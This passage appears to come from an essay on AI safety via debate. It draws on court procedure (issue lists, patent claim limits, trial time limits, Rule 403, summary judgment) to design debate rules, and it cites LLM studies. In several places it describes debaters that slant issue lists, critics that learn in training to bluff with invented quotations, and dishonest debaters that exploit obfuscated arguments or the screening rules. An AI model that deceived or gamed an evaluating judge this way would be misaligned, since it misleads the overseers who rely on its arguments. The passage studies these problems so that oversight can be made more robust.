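The same thing could easily happen in an AI debate. Two debaters with a zero-sum reward would contest every word of a list that determined what they could argue, and the debate judge would have to settle the wording before knowing anything about the subject. Limiting the negotiation to one exchange would be safer. If the debaters still disagreed about an issue, the list could include both wordings. The judge would have a little more to read but would not have to rule on which wording was fair, and comparing the two might show where the dispute lies.

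### Could a model draft a neutral list?

A neutral drafter would remove much of the conflict. Most respondents to the 2026 survey (68%) saw a possible role in disclosure for specialist court officials or a supervising solicitor, although judges were less keen. In an AI debate, another model is the obvious candidate for neutral drafter.

*LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the issues in a lawsuit. Legal experts identified 1,303 disputed issues in 430 Chinese civil cases, about three per case. Each model received the claim and the defence and had to list the issues. Another model then checked which of the listed issues matched the experts'.

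The F1 score combines the share of the model's issues that were correct with the share of the experts' issues that the model found. If the experts and the model each listed three issues, and two of the model's were correct, its score would be about 0.67. In a second version of the test, the model also received five common issues for that type of lawsuit from a library that experts had compiled.

| Model | Finding the issues | With the library | Finding and fully classifying them |
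|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.185 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.464 | 0.495 | 0.098 |

The library helped every model find more issues. Detailed instructions on how to think about legal issues didn't, and they lowered GPT-5.2's score to 0.475.

The last column, which gives scores without the library, shows that the models had trouble identifying each issue's role, such as whether it was an element of the claim or a defence. When Xie and colleagues looked only at issues the models had found correctly, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both scored about 0.71 on this broad distinction, and 0.55 and 0.51 respectively on the most detailed categories. If the drafter of a list of issues mistakes a defence for an element, it may put the burden of persuasion on the wrong side or misjudge which answer would end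 the case.

The test was easier than real drafting in one respect. Xie and colleagues could not get enough original pleadings, so they used GPT-4o to reconstruct them from the judges' summaries, which probably left out much of the padding and slanted wording that make real lists hard to draft. It was harder in another respect, because the experts could read the court's reasoning and final judgment when they identified the issues, while the models could not. When experts checked the automatic matching, it was right about whether two issues matched 85% of the time. Newer models will probably do better at all of these tasks.

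However, a high score would not show that a list was neutral. The matching model checked whether two descriptions referred to the same underlying dispute, so it could match "whether staff knew about this spill" with "whether the shop took reasonable care", although the first wording favours the shop.

The best available evidence on slant is indirect. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the judge and the two parties in 100 Chinese civil cases. The model judge identified the disputed issues, heard evidence and argument on them, and wrote a judgment. Another model scored each judgment against the real one. The average score was higher with the full simulation than when the judge model only read the facts and decided. It rose from 5.11 to 5.19 with one judge model, from 4.68 to 5.03 with a second and from 4.98 to 5.31 with a third.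 The paper does not give the maximum score, so the differences are more informative than the levels. The differences are small and reflect the whole procedure, not just the identification of issues.

Two further experiments, on 30 of the cases, are more relevant to drafting. After the main stages of each simulated trial, a model summarised the disputed issues, the findings on the evidence and the important figures for use in later stages. When Chen and colleagues replaced only this model with weaker ones, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.07 with one and 5.00 with the other. A poor record of what is in dispute therefore seems to make the results noticeably worse even if the judge stays the same.

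They also made one party a stronger advocate, which raised the score to 5.82 when that party was the plaintiff and lowered it to 4.91 when it was the defendant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff helps the judge see what the claims are. But if plaintiffs won most of the real cases, a judge swayed by a persuasive plaintiff would also score higher, without understanding the case any better. Either way, one side's skill affected the result, so a model that drafts a list after reading both sides' arguments may well adopt the better advocate's framing.

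Researchers could test for this by giving a drafting model the same dispute several times, each time making one side's opening longer or more polished without adding substance, and seeing whether the list changes. They could also show the finished list to people who know the subject and ask which side they think wrote it. If the list is neutral, their guesses should be no better than chance.

AI developers, unlike courts, can also ask a debater to draft the list before telling it which answer it will defend. A lawyer always knows who the client is, but a model with an even chance of arguing either side has the same expected reward whatever it writes, so it gains nothing by slanting the list or by making it useful. Developers would have to reward usefulness separately, for instance by measuring how often judges who work from the list reach the right answer on questions with known answers.

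## Limits on the number of claims and the length of argument

A list of issues may be too long to work through even if both sides agree on it. The bluntest remedy is to cap the number of points each side may raise, or the pages or hours it may use. The English business courts limit pages, while American patent courts limit the number of points. In the leading American patent case, the judge imposed a limit without knowing which points mattered.

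### The Katz litigation

A patent ends with a numbered list of patent claims, each defining something that the owner can stop others from making, using or selling. The owner needs to win on only one, so every extra patent claim gives it another chance. The defendant has to prepare separate defences for each patent claim. It can argue that its product does not fit the claim, or that the claim is invalid because prior art (earlier publications or products) already contained the invention or made it obvious.

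Ronald Katz's company owned patents on automated telephone systems, such as those that take callers' information and direct them to an operator or a computer. In 2005 and 2006 it filed 25 lawsuits, which ended up before one judge in California. According to *In re Katz Interactive Call Processing Patent Litigation* (2011), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, the company asserted 1,975 claims from 31 patents against 165 defendants in 50 groups of related companies.

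Both sides accepted that the case needed a limit. Some defendants proposed 40 patent claims per lawsuit, falling to 20 after the exchange of evidence. Katz proposed 50 per group of defendants, also falling to 20. The judge settled on these rules:

1. Katz chooses up to 40 patent claims against each group.
2. After the exchange of evidence, Katz cuts these to 16 per group.
3. The total across all groups is at most 64.
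4. Katz can add a patent claim if it raises an issue of infringement or validity that the chosen ones do not.

The last rule let Katz add a patent claim beyond the limit if it could show that a defence against one it had already chosen would not work in much the same way against the new one. Suppose a defendant says that its callers speak, while the chosen patent claim requires them to press keys. Another patent claim that requires key presses would fail for the same reason, so adding it would be pointless. A patent claim that covers speech would need a different defence, so Katz could add it.

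Katz never tried to show this for any particular patent claim. It argued that 64 was too few, and asked the judge to set aside the claims it had not chosen so that it could use them later. The judge refused but was flexible about the total, and Katz eventually selected almost 100. Every patent claim it had selected against the defendants in the appeal then failed. Katz appealed, arguing in part that these judgments might also prevent it from ever using the patent claims it had been forced to leave out.

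The Federal Circuit upheld the limit, although it reversed some of the judge's other rulings. The defendants had given examples of duplicate claims and pointed out that the patents came from a few common documents. Nobody had analysed all 1,975 patent claims, so the limit might have been too strict, but the safety valve allowed for that. The court thought it fair to make Katz identify the exceptions because Katz could do so best. It added that an appeals court could overturn a refusal to admit a patent claim that raised a distinct issue. It also said that a limit might conceivably come too early for the patent owner to know which claims raised distinct issues.

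This method spared the judge from reading 1,975 patent claims. It worked because many of the claims were near-duplicates, so a few could represent the rest. Forty complaints about a program's naming and formatting are probably similar enough to handle the same way, but three hundred linked estimates in a bridge design are not, because each could be wrong in its own way.

### Limits in stages

*A Model Order Limiting Excess Patent Claims and Prior Art* (Rader, Davis and colleagues, 2013), written by a committee of judges and lawyers, proposes default limits for any patent case. At each stage, the patent owner chooses its claims, and the defendant chooses its prior art 14 days later.

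| Stage | Patent claims | Prior-art references |
|---|---|---|
| After the defendant hands over documents showing how its product works | 10 per patent, 32 in total | 12 per patent, 40 in total |
| After the judge rules on what the words of the patent claims mean | 5 per patent, 16 in total | 6 per patent, 20 in total |

Each side makes its second choice from its first. It can ask for more, but must say why it needs those particular additions.

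The committee was worried about the opponent as well as the judge. A party that asserts a hundred patent claims often knows roughly which few it will pursue, but its opponent has to prepare for all of them. A debater with a word limit has the same difficulty when it faces forty complaints and doesn't know which ones the other side will pursue.

The committee's parent body, an advisory council to the Federal Circuit, removed the order from its website after two days because the court had not endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Advisory Council Provides Unofficial Guidance to Further Streamline Patent Litigation*. Individual courts could still adopt the order. The Eastern District of Texas' *Model Order Focusing Patent Claims and Prior Art to Reduce Costs* (2013) kept its numerical limits but moved the deadlines so that each side would see how the other read the patent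 claims before making its first choice.

By the final stage, the Texas version also counts each combination of references as a separate reference. A defendant can argue that two or more earlier inventions together make a new one obvious, so 20 references could otherwise yield 190 arguments from pairs alone. A debater limited to five objections could similarly pack several into each, so a debate rule would need to define what counts as one objection.

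Some data show how much patent cases shrink before trial. Summersgill, Major and colleagues (2024), in *Claim Limits and Claim Narrowing*, counted 175 patent claims in 34 trials held in 2022 in the busiest patent courts, or about five per trial. They also collected two dozen orders limiting patent claims. In one case, the patent owner had to cut 629 claims to 15. In another, between the tractor makers Deere and AGCO, the judge cut 200 claims to 39, then 20, then 10, and Deere took two to trial.

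These figures show that patent owners can manage with far fewer claims than they start with. They don't show that limits save money or leave the result unchanged, because nobody compared similar cases with and without limits. The 198 claims Deere dropped may all have been weak, or they may have included a good one that Deere gave up to stay within the limit. Summersgill and colleagues are lawyers who have obtained such limits for defendants.

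Negotiating a limit can create a separate dispute. When Motorola sued Apple over more than 180 patent claims, the parties asked for a hearing on how to narrow the case, and the judge complained of having to "mop up a mess they made". Summersgill and colleagues therefore propose the same starting limits for every case, with 25 patent claims allowed early on and 10 shortly before the experts submit their reports. Fixed limits give the parties less to argue about, but they will suit some cases badly.

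### Equal time is not equal treatment

American judges increasingly limit each side's hours at trial. Engstrom (2018), in *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits*, doubts that this saves much time. The judge has to work out how many hours the case needs, and the lawyers spend time deciding what to cut, and those who get ten hours tend to use all ten.

Time limits also reward wasting the opponent's time. Mark Lanier, a trial lawyer, told Engstrom that witnesses for the other side had answered simple questions at enormous length. A side with hours to spare can also refuse to stipulate to obvious facts, forcing its opponent to spend time proving them. Time limits can therefore undermine the agreements on facts that courts like the Tax Court work hard to get.

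Judges usually give both sides the same number of hours. Engstrom shows why this may be unfair, using a study of trials in three states in 1985, before time limits were common. The table gives the median time each side took in civil jury trials.

| Type of case | Plaintiff | Defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Motor accident | 5 h 36 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Contract | 7 h 2 min | 3 h 52 min |
| Professional malpractice | 8 h 20 min | 5 h 26 min |
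| Defective product | 16 h 4 min | 5 h 38 min |

In a typical product case, a limit of six hours per side would cut the plaintiff's time by more than 60% without reducing the defendant's. Proving every element of a claim takes longer than defeating one. Some of the plaintiffs' extra time may have been padding, but padding is unlikely to explain all of a nearly three-to-one gap. A debater defending a chain of subclaims has the same disadvantage against a critic with an equal word limit.

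The evidence on whether time limits lead to wrong verdicts is mostly anecdotal. One lawyer told Engstrom that in an insurance trial with nine hours a side, both sides rushed through the explanation of how the business works, and the jury deliberated for 16 hours without reaching a verdict. In the Civil Jury Project's *Time Limits in Civil Jury Trials*, a judge who favours limits replies to Engstrom that they never had to cut a lawyer off in many years on the bench. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lawyer who finishes on time may have left out something important, and the judge would have no way to know.

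In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020) studied civil appeals in three federal courts and found no evidence that shorter written arguments are more persuasive. Such evidence would have suggested that length limits do the parties little harm. If anything, longer arguments seemed to go with success for the side bringing the appeal. Perhaps strong appeals give lawyers more to write about, in which case a limit would cut good arguments. But if length itself sways judges, a limit would help protect them from that influence.

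### Short arguments can mislead too

A word limit addresses only one of the four rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested in their detective debates. The table shows how far each device moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

| Device | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
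| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Extra length has the largest estimated effect, but the differences between the devices could easily be due to chance. The longer side also gave one more supporting reason than it did in the original debate, and the merit of that reason may explain some of the shift. The other three devices would fit comfortably within a 100-word limit.

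Speaking order may matter more than any of these. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues used only four stories and ran each in only one order. The truthful side spoke first in two of them, and those two may just have been easier. With a model as judge, developers can run each debate in both orders and check whether the order changes the verdict.

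The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Pointing judges towards such evidence might help, but the people who focused on it may simply have been more careful readers.

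### Rule 403 and a screening mediator

American courts deal with misleading material through rules of evidence. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if its value is "substantially" outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time or needless repetition.

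Suppose the customer who slipped wants to prove that someone fell at another branch of the shop a year earlier. This has a little value because it may suggest that the company trains its staff badly. But the shop would dispute what happened there, and the jury would have to consider that dispute as well as the original case. A judge could reasonably exclude the evidence. The judge would still admit the only video of the spill, even if it took an hour to watch. The word "substantially" means that evidence is admitted when the balance is close.

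Unlike a cap, Rule 403 requires the judge to give a reason for excluding a particular item, and Engstrom notes that an appeals court can review that reason more easily than a time limit. But a cap leaves the choice to the lawyers, who know the case better, and doesn't require anyone to rule on each item. Rule 403 works best when the court judge screens the evidence and a jury decides the facts. A debate judge who did both would already have read whatever it excluded.

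*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (O'Keefe, 2020) suggests two ways to use rules of evidence in AI debate. Developers could train debaters not to make certain types of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the debate judge sees them. O'Keefe argues that courts have learned from long experience which kinds of evidence people tend to misjudge. For example, the rules restrict evidence of a person's general character and attacks on a witness's religious beliefs.

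A reader of the post asked why these rules should be expected to have evolved towards truth rather than the other needs of a legal system. The people who wrote them could also have been mistaken about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated purpose, and that most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for human error. Some rules serve other ends, such as keeping conversations between lawyer and client private, but these are few and courts read them narrowly.

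That is a decent answer to the question about purpose, but it doesn't show that the rules work. Developers could test this by running debates with and without each rule, and some rules will probably be useless. For instance, courts limit testimony about what someone said outside court largely because the other side can't question the absent speaker, but a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent.

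A mediator would have to decide which points matter before the debate judge has heard the argument, and if it removed a decisive point, the judge would never find out. Moving excluded points to an appendix would be safer, because the judge could open it if the losing debater objected. The mediator should also leave doubtful points in, as courts do under Rule 403.

### More turns for a weaker judge

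Caps can limit the number of turns as well as their length. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn helped in one case, where they gave the solver of each mathematics problem a rebuttal after the critique. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Over the course of training, this judge's verdicts were most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critic, and least reliable with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. A solver trained under the weakened judge with a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal.

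A rebuttal may have helped with the weakened judge because the critic had learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The rebuttal let the solver correct these claims, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from later rebuttals when they used existing models without further training. The value of an extra turn may therefore depend on how weak the judge is and what the critic has learned in training.

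This is a reason to be careful about limiting turns, but only a weak reason to drop word limits, since the rebuttals had a word limit too. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced a player's reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy did not fall. Several short turns may therefore be better than a few long ones. A program could also check quotations against the solution to catch invented ones, so that the solver could use its words for the mathematics.

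### A cap with a way round it

The main danger of a cap is that it can exclude the decisive point. Suppose a critic has forty objections to a program and may pursue five. The cap does no harm if the critic knows which line deletes the user's files, but if it can't tell which objection matters and picks five at random, it has only a 12.5% chance of including the right one. In the bridge design, ten challenges spread over three hundred estimates would find the single error 1 time in 30. A cap on challenges therefore helps against swamping but makes an obfuscated argument even harder to expose.

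Word limits also favour whichever side has the shorter case. "This line deletes your files" takes five words, while showing that a long program is safe may take pages. In OpenAI's iceberg debate, by contrast, the side exposing the flaw needed more words. Equal limits are thus a poor default. Developers could instead test different limits for each role on questions with known answers, and keep the pair under which the judge is most often right.

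The patent orders suggest applying the cap in stages. A critic might list ten objections in a sentence each, read a one-sentence answer to each, and then choose three to argue in full, having seen which answers were weak.

A version of the safety valve from the Katz case would let the critic add an objection by explaining in one sentence why the earlier answers do not address it. The judge would need to read only that sentence to decide whether to allow the objection. A small penalty, cancelled if the objection succeeded, would discourage the critic from trying this with all forty objections.

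Developers would also have to decide what happens to the objections that a critic drops. Rader and colleagues listed the same question about dropped patent claims among their key issues, but did not answer it in their order. In a debate, a dropped objection should count as neither conceded nor refuted. Otherwise, a critic that kept to the cap would be accepting most of its opponent's argument.

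## Summary judgment in the US federal courts

Summary judgment lets a judge in the American federal courts end a lawsuit, or remove part of it, without a trial. It tests whether a dispute matters, which a cap on the number of disputes doesn't do. The federal courts adopted the procedure in 1938. English courts had used it since the nineteenth century, at first only for claims to fixed sums of money.

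### Two questions in order

Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a court to grant summary judgment if the party asking for it shows that there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law entitles that party to win. Either side can ask for summary judgment, normally until 30 days after the exchange of evidence ends. *The Summary Judgment Framework* (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025), written for law students, explains that a party can attack a claim by challenging just one of its elements.

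The judge first asks whether the disputed fact could change the outcome. The judge can decide this from the law behind the claim, without looking at the evidence. A dispute about an immaterial fact, such as the manager's rudeness after the fall, can't prevent summary judgment, however good the evidence is on each side.

If the fact could change the outcome, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could decide it either way. Suppose the two sides disagree about how long the water lay on the floor. If the customer only feels it had been there for ages, and the shop has a video of a bottle breaking two minutes before the fall, no reasonable jury could find that the water had been there for two hours. But if one witness saw a puddle at noon and a cleaner remembers a dry floor at ten to two, the jury has to decide, even if the judge would believe the cleaner.

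In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the judge should not weigh the evidence at this stage. The judge must believe the evidence of the party opposing summary judgment and draw all reasonable inferences in its favour. That party still needs more than a trace of evidence; it must have enough for a jury to find for it.

How much evidence a party needs to survive summary judgment depends on the standard of proof at trial. Liberty Lobby, a lobbying group, and its founder sued a magazine over 28 statements and two illustrations that portrayed them as neo-Nazis. As public figures, they needed clear and convincing evidence that the magazine knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An appeals court let nine of the 30 claims continue after applying the ordinary standard, more likely than not. The Supreme Court told it to apply the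 clear and convincing standard instead.

Even when disputed facts prevent a judge from ending a lawsuit by summary judgment, Rule 56 lets the judge treat other facts as established for the rest of the case, which leaves fewer issues to resolve.

### Pointing to a gap in the evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986) dealt with a party that has no evidence of its own but thinks its opponent can't prove the claim. Louis Catrett, a construction worker, died in 1979, and his widow sued 15 companies over his exposure to asbestos. One of them, Celotex, asked for summary judgment because she had not named a witness who could testify that he had worked with its products. An appeals court rejected the request because Celotex had offered no evidence that he hadn't.

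The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Catrett's widow would have the burden of persuasion on this issue at trial, so Celotex only had to point out that she lacked evidence, and she then had to supply some. Under the appeals court's rule, Celotex would have had to prove that Catrett was never exposed to its asbestos products during his whole working life.

Justice Brennan dissented about the result but accepted this principle, and described how the exchange should work:

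1. The party asking for summary judgment names the element and goes through the evidence exchanged so far to show the gap. It can't just assert that the opponent has no evidence.
2. If the court's file already contains relevant evidence, the opponent can point to it. The party asking must then explain why that evidence is inadequate.
3. The opponent can defend the evidence, add more, or explain why it needs more time to look.
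4. The judge decides whether a genuine dispute remains. If in doubt, the judge leaves the issue for trial.

A party with the burden of persuasion can't get summary judgment by pointing to a gap in the other side's evidence. A customer suing a shop after slipping there, for example, would need enough evidence on every element of the claim to win if the shop offered nothing in reply.

### How the widow filled the gap

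The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the widow had produced enough evidence. In the D.C. Circuit's *Catrett v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1987), two of the three judges decided that she had, connecting Catrett to Celotex.

| What the widow needed to show | Evidence in the court's file |
|---|---|
| Catrett worked with an asbestos product called Firebar in 1971 | A letter from T. R. Hoff, an executive at his former employer, whom she planned to call as a witness |
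| His employer bought Firebar that year from a division of a company called Panacon | Sales records that Celotex had filed in an attempt to move the case to another court |
| Celotex was responsible for Panacon's ordinary liabilities | Celotex's own written answers about its 1972 merger with Panacon |

The majority admitted that each item gave her "less than overpowering support" but thought the items' "cumulative effect" was enough for a trial. Judge Bork disagreed. He thought that naming Hoff as a witness did not supply the specific facts Rule 56 required, because nothing showed that anyone could testify to Catrett's exposure from personal knowledge.

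This case shows the danger of testing evidence piece by piece. Evidence of the merger doesn't show where Catrett worked, and the sales records don't show who handled the product. A judge who required each document to prove by itself that Catrett used a Celotex product could have rejected them all.

The same thing can happen when the pieces don't form a chain. Suppose the customer has three independent signs that the water had been on the floor for two hours: dried footprints at its edge, a missing entry in the cleaning log, and a shopper who vaguely remembers stepping round something. Without these signs, a jury would put the chance that the customer is right at 25%. Each sign is twice as likely to appear if the customer is right as if the customer is wrong. Any one sign raises the chance to 40%, which is too low for the customer to win, but all three together raise it to about 73%.

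### How often courts grant summary judgment

In *Trends in Summary Judgment Practice* (2007), Cecil, Eyre and colleagues examined the records of about 15,000 cases in six federal courts for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Their figures leave out cases brought by prisoners.

| Share of cases | 1975 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked for summary judgment | 12% | About 19% |
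| The judge granted at least part of a request | 6% | 12% |
| Summary judgment ended the case | 3.7% | 7.8% |

Defendants made 2,526 of the requests and plaintiffs made 967. Results varied a lot by type of case. The next table shows how often requests succeeded at least in part, excluding those on which the judge never ruled.

| Type of case | Defendants' requests | Plaintiffs' requests |
|---|---|---|
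| Civil rights | 72% | 22% |
| Injury and other torts | 57% | 38% |
| Contract | 59% | 50% |
| Other | 59% | 57% |

These figures don't show whether the judges were right. Defendants may do well in civil rights cases because judges are too sceptical of the claims, or because more of the claims lack evidence. To tell which, we would have to know how the cases would have ended at trial.

Arthur Miller, a law professor, argued in 2003 that the Supreme Court's 1986 decisions had turned summary judgment from a rarely granted device into a powerful way of ending cases early. Cecil and colleagues found little support for this. The share of cases with a request had already risen to 17% by 1986, and an unusual number of asbestos cases may explain some of the rise just after that. After adjusting for the court and the type of case, they found no significant change in the success rate of requests over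 the 25 years. Stephen Burbank, whom *Rethinking Summary Judgment Empirics* quotes, had also concluded that the growth began in the 1970s.

Some earlier studies, including a 1990 article by Samuel Issacharoff and George Loewenstein, relied on published opinions. Cecil and colleagues consider counts based on these opinions unreliable because a judge who refuses summary judgment often doesn't publish an opinion. A researcher who reads only published decisions will therefore overestimate how often courts grant summary judgment. A developer who evaluated a debate screen only from the disputes it dropped would be similarly misled.

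Summary judgment often narrows a case without ending it. *Estimates of Summary Judgment Activity in Fiscal Year 2006* (Cecil and Cort, 2007) notes that parties often use it to remove defendants or issues, especially in civil rights cases with many defendants. *The Diminished Trial* (Engstrom, 2018) offers the hypothesis that this narrowing may help explain why the share of federal civil trials lasting one day rose from 46% in 1983 to 54% in 2016. Engstrom lists several other possible causes, including split trials and time limits, and the official figures count some contested hearings as trials.

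### What a failed request costs

In 2000, roughly six in ten cases with a request for summary judgment did not end in summary judgment. The parties in those cases had paid for the request and still had to settle or go to trial. Some of the work may still have helped by removing an issue or showing the parties how strong their cases were. Court records show no further action on about 29% of all requests, often because the parties settled first.

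Nobody seems to have measured how many hours lawyers spend on failed requests for summary judgment. IAALS's *Efficiency in Motion*, a study of court records from ten federal districts, reports success rates and how long judges took to rule, but not what the requests cost the parties. According to Law Week Colorado's *IAALS Focuses on Summary Judgment*, lawyers and judges had told the institute they had the impression that requests to end a case early added as much to cost and delay as other parts of the system. The institute also found that parties asked for summary judgment less often than expected.

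The Catrett case shows how long a failed request for summary judgment can take to resolve. The trial judge granted summary judgment in July 1982, and the appeals court reversed that decision in August 1987. After five years of appeals, the courts had decided only that the existing evidence did not justify ending the case without a trial. Most requests take far less time, but parties often make several. The Federal Judicial Center's *Summary Judgment Local Rules Study* (2008) found more than one request in 37% of the cases that had any.

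Whether a request for summary judgment saves time depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the request takes the two sides 60 hours in total and a trial would take 300. If the case would otherwise be certain to go to trial, the request saves time on average when it has more than a 20% chance of ending the case. If the case would otherwise have a 25% chance of reaching trial, the request needs more than an 80% chance. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of federal civil cases reached trial in 2000, so many successful requests probably replaced a settlement rather than a trial.

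This calculation is more favourable in AI debate, because debaters don't settle. A judge who needs 30 seconds to screen a dispute and five minutes to hear it saves time if screening removes more than one dispute in ten. Screening also requires extra work from the debaters, but that work may cost little.

### Are judges deciding too much?

Critics complain that judges weigh evidence when they should only screen it. In his dissent in the Liberty Lobby case, Justice Brennan wrote that he could not tell what a trial judge was "actually supposed to do". The majority had told judges not to weigh the evidence, yet had also told them to consider whether its quality and quantity would let a jury find it clear and convincing. It is hard to see how a judge could assess the quality of evidence without weighing it to some extent.

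The Supreme Court has sometimes corrected lower courts that went too far in allowing summary judgment. In *Tolan v. Cotton* (2014), a man had sued a police officer for using excessive force, and an appeals court upheld summary judgment for the officer. The Supreme Court set that decision aside because the appeals court had not accepted the man's evidence as true, as courts must at that stage. An appeal can catch such mistakes, but only if the losing party can afford one.

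The complaint is especially common in employment cases, which often depend on why an employer did something. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge* (2007), federal judge Nancy Gertner told lawyers that summary judgment should be a "last resort" but had become the usual procedure in the areas where it was least suitable. Employers' lawyers disputed this. Connecticut Employment Law Blog's *Federal Courts May Not Be as Hostile for Employment Plaintiffs* (2007) cites Federal Judicial Center figures that somewhat support them. The figures show that parties requested summary judgment in 35% of employment discrimination cases, but it ended only 9 to 14% of these cases, depending on the district. Still, wrongly ending even a few percent of cases would seriously harm those plaintiffs.

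Another criticism is that the costs fall unevenly. For the request that reached the Supreme Court, Celotex filed a two-page statement and a three-page memorandum. The widow had to find documents about where her husband had worked a decade earlier and which company was now responsible for the product. Brennan warned that if a bare assertion were enough to support a request, defendants could use summary judgment to harass plaintiffs. A plaintiff whose case goes to trial would need this evidence anyway, but in a case that would otherwise have settled cheaply, the request adds a large expense.

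The format of a summary judgment request seems to matter less than critics or supporters might expect. *Revising Civil Rule 56* (Cooper, 2014) recounts that the federal rules committee considered a "point–counterpoint" procedure for presenting and answering requests when it revised the rule. The procedure would have made disputes easier to find, but it could also have encouraged judges to consider facts one at a time. The final rule does not require it. The Federal Judicial Center compared districts with different local rules on summary judgment and found very few differences, and it could not attribute any of them to those rules.

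### Early proof in mass injury cases

Summary judgment normally comes after the parties have had a fair chance to collect evidence, but in cases with hundreds or thousands of claimants, some judges demand basic proof much sooner. Lawyers call these demands Lone Pine orders, after a 1986 New Jersey case about landfill pollution. Each claimant typically has to produce some evidence of contact with the harmful substance and a doctor's opinion that it caused the illness. The judge can dismiss the claims of those who don't.

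Lone Pine orders can remove many unsupported claims before anyone pays to investigate them. But a claimant may need the defendant's records to show which chemicals were in the water, and an early deadline can end a good claim before the claimant gets them. These orders need an exception like the one in Rule 56, which lets a judge postpone a decision if a party explains which facts it can't yet obtain and why.

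The new federal rule on multidistrict litigation, which judges need not follow, may lead to more early tests of this kind. The law firm Jones Day expects it to prepare the way for early challenges to weak claims (*New Federal Rule Will Help Discourage Meritless Claims in Multidistrict Litigation*, 2025).

A debate could similarly require the critic to give one line of evidence for each of its forty complaints before the judge reads any of them in full. The critic should be able to ask for more time if it first needs to question the other debater about what a statement means.

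### A materiality screen for debate

Applied to debate, the first question under Rule 56 becomes a rule that a dispute is dropped if its outcome wouldn't change the answer to the main question. If the main question is whether a program is safe to install, the rule would keep a dispute about whether line 212 deletes the user's files, and would normally drop one about whether the program's variables have confusing names.

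The rule can give the wrong result if the judge tests each dispute while assuming that the other disputed claims are true. Suppose the critic claims that line 212 and line 540 each delete the user's files, and the other debater denies both claims. The judge might dismiss the dispute over line 212 as immaterial because the program is unsafe anyway if line 540 deletes files, then dismiss the dispute over line 540 for the same reason. Nothing is then left to show that the program is unsafe, and the critic loses even though it was right.

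The screen should therefore drop a dispute only if it could not change the result under any combination of answers to the disputes still open. Checking every combination is impractical, since ten yes-or-no disputes have 1,024 combinations and forty have about a trillion. Instead, the debater who wants to keep a dispute can name one combination in which it changes the result, such as "if line 540 turns out to be harmless, line 212 decides whether the program is safe". The judge has to check only that combination.

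A debater should also be able to defend several disputes as a group. Suppose the strength of a bridge is the product of many estimates, and the design claims 20% more strength than the bridge needs. If thirty of the estimates are each 1% too high, correcting any one of them still leaves the calculated strength above what the bridge needs. Together they overstate the strength by about 35%, so the bridge is too weak. A screen that tested the estimates one at a time would drop all thirty disputes.

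The procedure could run as follows:

1. A debater asks the judge to drop a dispute and explains in a sentence why neither answer would change the result.
2. The opponent can name a combination of answers, or a group of disputes, that makes it matter.
3. The judge drops the dispute only if the opponent has no plausible reply. If in doubt, the judge keeps it.
4. The judge records the dropped dispute and the reason.

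A dishonest debater could invent far-fetched combinations to keep trivial disputes in the debate, so the screen will not remove everything it should. This is acceptable because keeping a trivial dispute wastes a few minutes, whereas dropping a decisive one can produce the wrong answer. A small penalty for failed requests would stop debaters from using the screen to waste time.

The second question under Rule 56, whether a reasonable jury could decide the point either way, is much riskier to use in AI debate. A debate judge knows less than the debaters and may think a point is one-sided because it has misunderstood the subject. Using this test also brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, where putting the burden of proof on either debater can let the dishonest side win. Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid this problem by moving the burden inside the protocol. Developers should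 probably start by screening points only for materiality.

### Catching a wrong screen

A judge who never hears a dropped dispute can't tell that it was decisive, so someone else has to check. The simplest check is an appeal, in which the losing debater picks one dropped dispute and a new judge reads the recorded reason for dropping it and decides whether to reopen it. This works if the debater knows which dispute would have saved its case, as it would with line 212. It works less well when the debater needs several dropped disputes together, so an appeal should be able to cover several at once.

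Developers can also audit the screen by having another judge hear a random sample of debates in full, including the dropped disputes. If the screen changes the verdict in 2% of debates, an audit of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such debate. The audit should include debates without appeals, because a debater that missed the importance of a point won't appeal if the screen drops it.

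When the full hearing produces a different verdict, the screen may still have been right, because all the extra material may have led the second judge to the wrong answer. The screen is meant to prevent that problem. Developers can tell these cases apart by running the audit on questions with known answers and counting separately how often only the full hearing gives the right answer and how often only the screen does.

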